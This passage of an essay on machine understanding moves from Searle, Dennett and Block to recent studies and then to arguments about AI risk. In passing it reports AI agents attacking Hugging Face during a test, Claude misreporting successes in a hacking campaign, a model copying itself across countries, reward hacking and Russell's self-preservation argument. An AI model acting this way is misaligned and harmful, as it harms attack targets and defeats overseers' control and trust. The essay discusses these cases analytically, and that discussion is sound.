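John Searle's best-known argument puts a person in much the same position. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank of Yale University that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story, because the program contained a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

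Searle imagines being locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass him more Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on their shapes. Without his knowing it, the papers contain stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

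He later put the argument into three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they handle symbols by their shape alone.
2. Human minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.

If all three premises are true, running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The second seems obvious to most people. Searle uses the room to support the third, because inside it he carries out every step of the program and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

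Some critics attack the first premise. A program on paper is purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical machine with effects on the world. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody, which argues that nobody could make a cake by following a recipe, because a recipe consists of symbols, symbols are not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". He adds that the reply would attribute minds to far too many things, since one could also describe his stomach as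 processing information.

The computer scientist John McCarthy was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he distinguishes the person who has memorised the rules from the process that person carries out. The process might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. The philosopher David Cole gives a reason to distinguish them. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?", the answers will depend on the personality that the programmers wrote into the rules, not on Searle. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands it, though it doesn't follow that something does.

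According to the robot reply, people learn what a hamburger is mostly by seeing and eating them, and a computer's symbols would also be connected to real things if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answers that the cameras would only send him more symbols, and he would hand back others without knowing that they moved the robot's arms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only a connection that runs through a man with a rule book. Some other kind of connection between symbols and things might still give the symbols meaning.

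Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. He holds that the brain's biology produces understanding and that a program alone cannot produce it. He also assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument is about what goes on inside a machine and puts no limit on what the machine can do.

### Minds that answer too late

A modern language model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token of an answer. A person doing one calculation every second would take about 1,700 years.

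The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that the right program could give a machine a mind, but only if it runs fast enough. He writes that a creature that cannot work out what is changing around it in time to look after itself is "not practically intelligent", however complex it is.

One of Dennett's examples comes from *Flatland*, an 1884 novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that a flat brain could not work because its wires could not cross. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at each crossing, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could then compute whatever a three-dimensional one can, but it would be too slow to control a body as a human brain does.

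Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and perhaps built from beer cans and string. In one sense they have the same abilities, because they compute the same results. But if the fast machine needs half a second to step out of the way of a car, the slow one needs nearly six days. He thinks this is reason enough to call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one. Speed matters only relative to the surroundings, however. If the rest of the world slowed down by the same factor, the slow machine would do just as well.

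Dennett also bet that only a living brain would ever be fast enough. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. IBM's Roadrunner computer reached that rate in 2008. This didn't settle the bet, because Dennett had allowed that the estimate might be far too low. The bet looks much weaker now that language models write faster than people talk, though he had in mind a robot that could also walk around, like C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

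Dennett holds that a mind too slow for its surroundings hardly counts as a mind. If he is right, speed does more than multiply what a mind can already do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that even extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with the example of aliens who think a thousand times as fast as people do, since meeting them would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

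In *Mind and Baud Rate*, Suber (1989) distinguishes the internal speed a mind might need to exist from the external speed a creature needs to survive. Dennett's argument concerns only the speed needed for survival. If minds have no minimum internal speed, a slowed-down brain could be "just as sharp, only slower". Suber also suspects that the Chinese Room persuades people partly because it is so slow. Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrate how slowness can mislead with the example of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, far too slowly to produce visible light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave.

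Much of this dispute is about what should be called a "mind". A system's capacity for harm depends on whether it can understand a particular task in time to carry it out. Suppose a system needs a week to work out which valves would burst a water company's oldest pipe. It could still plan an attack for next month, but it couldn't run the pumps during a storm. Understanding and speed are therefore separate features, but many tasks require a minimum of both.

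### A machine with all the answers

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which people exchange written messages with a machine, which passes if they cannot tell it from a person. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that would pass this test without thinking. A very large team first writes down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

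Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its use of language, not its inner workings.

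No one could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible exchanges of 100 words is

20,000^100 ≈ 10^430

Most possible 100-word exchanges would be nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 exchanges would remain, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's rough figure for an hour's conversation is 10^1500. He replies that a machine storing all the sensible conversations only has to be possible in principle, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

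Real AI systems are too small to contain a list of answers to everything that people might type. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from country to country in Palisade's experiment, fits into 432 billion bits. A program can replace such a list only by using patterns, as the rules of multiplication replace an endless table of products.

A compact system can cope with new cases without having captured how the world works, because it may rely on other patterns. Shannon's procedure relied on patterns in English. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published a small program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might display a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program worked because people talk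 about themselves in predictable ways and are easy to fool.

A system can also rely on the wrong pattern. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place did well until the researchers moved the coin. Correct answers on new cases are much stronger evidence of understanding if, in some of those cases, the shortcut and the real dependence lead to different answers. A compact system that keeps answering those cases correctly has probably captured something about how the world works, though only for the kinds of cases tested.

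Block also describes compact machines that he doubts are intelligent. One predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. It needs the laws of physics and a starting position instead of a giant list. This is a good objection to the claim that a compact machine must be able to think. But the machine uses regularities in the world, and it could predict what the person would do in situations nobody had written down.

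### Working understanding

Philosophers of science have studied this ability to handle unfamiliar situations. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Jonathan Kvanvig, a philosopher of knowledge, holds that a person can know many separate facts about a subject without understanding it, because understanding requires grasping how the facts explain and support one another.

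A system has working understanding if it has a good enough model of how things depend on one another, whether or not it is conscious. This understanding can be partial, and a system may have it in one subject but not in another.

Suppose a water tower holds 300 cubic metres. Two pumps each supply 40 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses 80, so the level stays the same. Someone who had memorised a year of readings could correctly predict tomorrow's level. But the readings would be no help if one pump failed for the first time. Someone who knew how the level depends on the pumps could calculate

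hours until empty = water stored ÷ (use per hour − supply per hour) = 300 ÷ (80 − 40) = 7.5

Both people would answer questions about ordinary days correctly, so the questioner can find out which of them has a model only by asking about something that is not in the records.

A spreadsheet with this formula has a little working understanding. It can predict the effect of any change in supply, but it cannot predict that people will use less water after a radio warning. An experienced engineer's model would cover both.

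Searle would object to calling any of this understanding. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands stories in English well, in French less well and in German even less well. But he says the computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing at all. He means conscious understanding, which a person has when the word "hamburger" means something to them. In his terms, the computer lacks "intentionality", the property of being about something.

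Philosophers dispute how this kind of understanding relates to consciousness. In 2010 Searle summarised his conclusion as one about "consciousness or intentionality", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support a conclusion about consciousness. A program might understand language without being conscious, and a robot might be conscious in the way a dog is without understanding language. Dennett thinks that Searle's real topic was always consciousness, and that his argument rests on how things seem to the man in the room.

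Neither kind of understanding includes caring about what one understands. A toxicologist and a poisoner may know exactly the same things about arsenic.

### Competence without comprehension

Good results don't always require a model. In his later work, Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that work well even though their owner doesn't know why. His main example is natural selection, which produced eyes and wings without a plan.

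*From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) compares a termite mound with the similarly shaped Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had an idea of the whole building and made drawings and models for others to follow. No termite has any idea of the whole mound. Each worker responds to nearby conditions, such as where other workers have left mud, and together they build a structure that keeps the nest ventilated. Unlike Block's machine, whose cleverness came from programmers who understood the conversations, the mound was built without anyone understanding it.

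This kind of competence is limited by how it came about. The termites' responses suit the conditions their ancestors lived in, whereas an architect who understands air flow can design a building for an unfamiliar climate.

Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of simpler competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that a creature either has or lacks. This fits working understanding well, since each extra dependence a model captures lets it answer more questions about what would happen. Searle would reply that no number of such competences adds up to a grasp of meaning.

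### The octopus on the cable

Since about 2020, much of this debate has concerned language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It eventually learns to predict how one person will reply, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

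The octopus handles small talk without trouble. Then the remaining islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it cannot work out what she should do. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning.

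In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. A person blind from birth, for example, can know that orange is closer to red than to blue. A model might learn many such relations from text alone.

The octopus also learned from only two people, whereas developers train language models on trillions of words, including many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Current models can give the islander sensible advice. This weakens the example more than the conclusion. The octopus fails because it lacks the working understanding to predict what would work against a bear. A model that gives good advice may have that understanding, but Bender and Koller could still say that its words mean nothing to it.

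### Which kind of understanding matters for harm

Working understanding changes what a system can do. Suppose an attacker's program follows a stored plan to stop both of the water tower's pumps for 3.75 hours, the time 300 cubic metres of water would last. If the staff start a reserve pump that supplies 30 cubic metres an hour, the water will last six hours and the plan will fail. A program with a model of the tower could work out the new time and keep the pumps off longer. The staff could use the same calculation to decide how many reserve pumps they need.

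Whether conscious understanding would add to a machine's capacity for harm is disputed. According to Dennett, Searle often conceded that a device made of silicon chips might reproduce everything a brain does, at the same speed, and still have no mind. Dennett thinks this makes consciousness mysterious, because it would have no detectable effect on behaviour. The concession also means that a machine could have all of a person's capacity for harm without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

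The physicist Roger Penrose argues that consciousness does make a difference, because mathematicians consciously see the truth of statements that no computer program could establish. If he is right, there are limits to what an unconscious machine could work out, but many logicians reject his argument. In his global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposes that consciousness makes information available to many parts of the brain at once, which helps people deal with new situations. Engineers might be able to build the same arrangement into a machine, but experts disagree about whether that would make it conscious.

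Consciousness might also affect what a system wants, regardless of what it can do. Searle later relied on this idea when he dismissed Bostrom's fears about superintelligence.

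## How much current models understand

Tests like the moved coin can help show whether a system has working understanding. Language models have failed some of these tests in ways that would be odd in a person. The best models have also worked out the rules of games that nobody explained to them.

### Right definitions, wrong uses

Exams work because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same exams may reveal little about a language model, which could define a haiku correctly and still apply the definition wrongly. The problem is named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine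 the Great.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example of it. When asked to judge whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

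The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was more consistent, contradicting itself only 2% of the time, but it still got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks weren't too hard by giving examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores from people who took the same tests would have been better evidence. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may not apply to models from late 2026. But the warning about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates. If a water company trusted an agent with its valves because the agent could explain pressure surges, it would be assuming that an agent that can explain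 surges can also manage them, which is true of engineers but may not be true of models.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

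They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then gave the network some additional training to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

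force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) ÷ distance²

The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times.

A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the network could not have known the mass from the orbit alone. To allow for this, the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the additional training. Only the distance changed within each orbit. They also retrained the network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula was still wrong, though it did show the force weakening with distance.

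The same study suggests that such networks instead learn what their original training task requires. Networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

This small network, trained only on coordinates, is very different from a language model that has read physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the true force for ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the test shows that the models did not recognise where Newton's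 law applied. They might have used it correctly if told to.

### Changing a model's internal state

A correct answer isn't enough to tell how a system arrived at it, but researchers can examine a neural network while it runs. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are temporary, unlike the network's weights. Researchers can read them, or change them partway through and let the remaining layers continue.

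*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Simon Willison (2025) notes on his blog that the model used similar internal circuits for the same prompt in three languages. A system that had only memorised phrases would be unlikely to share circuits between languages.

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), went further by changing specific ideas inside a model. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern in the model's internal numbers makes it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand texts so that the pattern would reflect the word in general rather than its use in one sentence.

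One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the pattern for it appeared in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left everything else alone, the model's answer changed from eight to six.

This is stronger evidence than the answer "eight" on its own. A system that had stored the whole sentence would also answer "eight", but swapping spider for ant inside it would change nothing or produce nonsense. The answer "six" makes sense only if the model first identifies the animal the prompt describes and then looks up how many legs it has. In effect, the researchers asked what would have happened if things had been different, which is Woodward's test of a good explanation, and found out by changing the model's internals directly.

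The "spider" pattern might have partly encoded the answer "eight". To check, the researchers also swapped the patterns that represent the answers. Swapping the animal patterns took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer patterns, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number.

On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, the swap produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the right answer for China each time. Of 192 such swaps with other countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Many parts of the network can use the same idea, so these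 patterns act somewhat like the global workspace in Baars's theory.

Reading a model's internal state without changing it can mislead researchers about which information the model is using. When a model read a passage in Spanish, the pattern for "Spanish" appeared whatever the task was. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in that language, replacing the pattern with the one for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so it wasn't relying on that pattern to choose the language.

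Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, agrees that the results do not settle the question. The study is also limited because Anthropic was examining its own models, mostly from late 2025, and many swaps failed. The prompts tested simple facts about animals and countries. The results show that a model can combine two facts through an intermediate idea, which is much less than having an internal model of how a water network behaves.

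### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes closer to that. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game with no instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people, which penalises a system that just tries everything.

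When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used the same weights both times, so the gap comes from what information the surrounding software (the harness) lets the model keep between moves, not from what the model learned in training.

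On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so that they fit in its context window. Keeping this material affected the score more than reasoning for longer did. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second set-up.

Only the standard scores are comparable between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard set-up. Sol also did much better with different software. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard set-up. The makers of the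 agent software Strands Agents claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the standard test. Both companies have an interest in these results, but ARC Prize's own results point the same way.

A model can therefore score low despite having understanding that better software would bring out without further training. This matters for threat models because an attacker can choose whichever set-up works best.

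Astra's play also suggests that it had worked out the rules. On the second set-up, at its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the effects of controls and plans several moves long, all in a compact code of its own. In a third set-up that let it run programs, it came close to meeting the definition of working understanding when it wrote code to predict how guards in a maze would move and a tool to check those predictions against what happened.

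ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn everything a person can. The goals in these games are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas the same action on a real pipe may burst it one day but not the next. Developers also had six months in which they could have trained models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier tests in the series became less useful as training data came to target them.

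### Research that nobody could grade automatically

Research often doesn't show people quickly that an idea is wrong, as a game does by responding to every move. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two finished but unpublished papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a model no longer matches the data it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

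Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. Most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six.

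The agents began well, with ideas similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents could also get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems, which identified many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised. Like GPT-4o with its rhyme, the systems could recognise a fault without correcting it. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

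This may not have been a failure of understanding. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on their first conclusions. The study involved only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, though that agent found a real dataset to work with. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

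### Three readings

These results can be interpreted in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions about what happens when a model faces unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model runs a town's pumps.

A model may have real working understanding of some subjects and little of others. It could cope with a new kind of pump failure because it had learned how the water level depends on supply, but still fail in a hard frost because it had no good model of ice in pipes. Its failures would cluster by subject, and more training on frost should fix the ones that frost causes.

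Alternatively, models may understand things differently from people, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue. The model might handle both the broken pump and the frost, then open the wrong valve on an ordinary day because of an unusually worded label. Such failures would occur in subjects the model seemed to have mastered, and exams written for people would be poor at predicting them. The Othello networks show how such gaps could arise, since training did not require them to keep track of the parts of the board that did not affect the next move.

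If models are only skilled imitators, their performance should collapse in every subject on cases that don't resemble the training data. Such a model would run the pumps well until something happened that wasn't in the records, and better software around it would not help much.

Imitation alone explains the orbit network well, but it explains the newer evidence less well. It doesn't predict the answer "six" when researchers change the spider to an ant, and it could explain Astra's scores only if the training data had contained games very like those in the test. Patchy understanding fits the results best. It would also explain how the agents that attacked Hugging Face could break in despite a false belief about how their test worked, and how Claude could carry out much of the GTG-1002 campaign while claiming successes it had not had.

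Models' understanding may also be patchy in different places from a person's, and the evidence can't yet rule this out. The studies that found the strangest errors used older models, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether the remaining errors are ones a person would make. Repeating the potemkin tests on the strongest models of late 2026, and giving people the same tests, would help settle this. If the odd errors had mostly disappeared, operators could judge where a model is likely to fail roughly as they judge a new employee, by finding out what it has and hasn't learned. Otherwise, they would have to test each task separately, including the easy ones.

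## Whether a machine without understanding can be a threat

None of these results would show understanding by John Searle's standard, however well the models did, because he held that a computer only handles symbols by their shape. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded from this that superintelligent computers that rise up and kill people by themselves are "not a real danger".

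### Searle's argument from motives

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes the main passages in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Searle's argument has three premises:

1. A superintelligence that set out to destroy people would need a real malicious motive.
2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.

Searle finds it easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every person in sight, and he accepts that a computer can fly a plane or drive a car without being conscious. He denies only that a computer could set out to destroy people because of its own beliefs and desires.

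Peter Levine of Tufts University defends the argument in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He says computers don't want anything, so they are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs. He notes that Searle does not answer the objection that consciousness might arise by itself once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine thinks anyone who believes this has to argue for it, and he points out that his laptop, unlike a mouse, can't feel fear.

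Most of Searle's critics leave that question open. They deny that a machine needs a real motive to be dangerous.

### Harm without malice

Programs without motives have already done a lot of damage, including Knight Capital's trading program and the Slammer worm. Searle could answer that the trading program malfunctioned, that the worm was a tool somebody released, and that neither intended anything. A harder question is whether a machine without motives could carry out a long series of harmful steps that nobody told it to take.

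Bostrom thinks it could. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. It doesn't hate anyone. Bostrom had also dealt with Searle's point in an endnote, where he writes that a machine could have "true intentionality" but that this seems irrelevant to his book. According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, Searle's review never mentions the passage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.)

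Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the worry is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that serve the designer's specified goal well. One problem is that the goal may leave out things people care about. A system that looks for the best way to reach a goal will often push anything the goal doesn't mention to an extreme.

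Suppose a water company tells a program to minimise the cost of each cubic metre it pumps, and the electricity to pump one costs 10 pence at night and 30 pence by day. The cheapest plan is to pump only at night. If the town uses 80 cubic metres an hour and its full tower holds 300, the taps run dry less than four hours after the pumps stop each morning. The program made no provision for daytime supply because the goal didn't include it, and a better program with the same goal would only find the same plan sooner.

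Russell also warns that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal, because it can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. Levine's comparison with furniture doesn't account for this. Unlike a table, a planning program chooses between actions according to their results, whether or not it wants anything in Searle's sense.

Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's reply, makes the same point with chess. Searle had argued that IBM's computer Deep Blue did not really play chess when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was not conscious of playing. Bensinger imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would care about which moves the machine tends to make and how good it is at winning, not whether it meets a philosopher's definition of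 a chess player.

He also compares such machines to invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them, simply by being good at taking limited resources. The comparison counters the idea that harm requires malice, but it is little help in judging how likely the harm is, since most species that people carry to new places never become a serious nuisance. Bensinger concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. This concession does little to help Searle, because he accepted that an unconscious machine might reproduce everything a brain does.

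Hibbard argues that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He is replying to Searle, who says in the review that anyone trying to build an artificial brain must get the inner processes right, and that behaviour is otherwise irrelevant. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants to build a mind. But a computer that drives a car can run somebody over even if it isn't conscious, and Hibbard points to the effort that Google had put into making its self-driving cars safe.

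### What survives of Searle's argument

Searle's view is more relevant to blame. Philosophers commonly hold people responsible for an action only if they could have known what they were doing and could respond to reasons against it, including moral ones. If Searle is right, a program doesn't fully meet either condition. Blame would then fall on the people who built it, released it or told it what to do, and punishing the program would make no sense.

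Searle's claim about initiative holds up less well. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, accepts the Chinese Room for the sake of argument in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He uses the term "z-desire" (z for zombie) for whatever structure in a machine plays the role that a desire plays in a person. A chess program that adjusts its own settings by playing many fast games against itself may give a high value to positions with both rooks on the same file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. By Searle's account this is only a z-desire, but it still affects how the program plays.

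Häggström argues that a paperclip machine could form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way. The chess example shows that unplanned subgoals can arise, but not how far they could go, because chess is much smaller than the world a paperclip machine would have to deal with. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because OpenAI's agents chose it themselves as a step towards passing a test, though in Searle's terms they had no desire to do so.

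Searle can still say that the top-level goal came from people, since OpenAI trained the agents and gave them the test. Where the goal came from matters for deciding who should pay for the damage, but knowing it would not have helped Hugging Face's security staff.

### Too dull to be dangerous

Another reassuring argument, which needs no theory of consciousness, is that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also understand what people want. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the paperclip story requires a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains, yet so stupid that it wreaks havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar objection in the *New York Times* in 2019 to an example of Russell's, in which people ask a machine to return carbon dioxide in the air to its pre-industrial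 level and it does so by getting rid of them. She doubted that a machine could outwit humanity and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

According to this argument, a system that understands people well enough to defeat them will also understand what they meant by their instructions, so a system that doesn't understand what they meant will not be intelligent enough to defeat them.

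The usual reply is that a system can know what people meant without being moved to do it. A con artist, for example, has to know what his victim wants, but he doesn't use that knowledge to help him. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it morally ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, this knowledge would give it no reason to stop making them.

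Pinker supplies part of this reply himself in an earlier comment that MIRI quotes, where he says that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He meant that clever machines need not want to dominate anyone, but if he is right, they also need not want to respect their makers' intentions.

For years this reply rested mostly on thought experiments. Dung's examples come from video games, where a system may collect points by going round in circles without playing the game as its makers intended. Such a system probably doesn't know what its makers intended, so it doesn't show that a system can know this without caring about it. The Hugging Face agents come closer, because they joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical, at least according to the reasoning they wrote out.

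The other half of the dilemma is also weak, because a system can understand some things well and others poorly. It could be very good at finding flaws in water pump software but poor at judging what the pumps' owner would want. Even if it weren't intelligent enough to defeat humanity, it might still be able to cut off a town's water.

Pinker and Mitchell are right about some of the older stories, in which a machine takes an instruction absurdly literally. Current language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually interpret requests sensibly. A chatbot asked for help reducing carbon dioxide will not suggest killing everyone. Misreading an instruction now looks less worrying than training that rewards something other than what the developers wanted, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place.

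Pinker adds that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly give it control of the universe without testing it. Testing catches many faults, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, after OpenAI had tried to isolate them.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claim to have found a logical flaw in the case for existential risk, by which they mean a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce that case to two premises:

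1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named after the two axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently.

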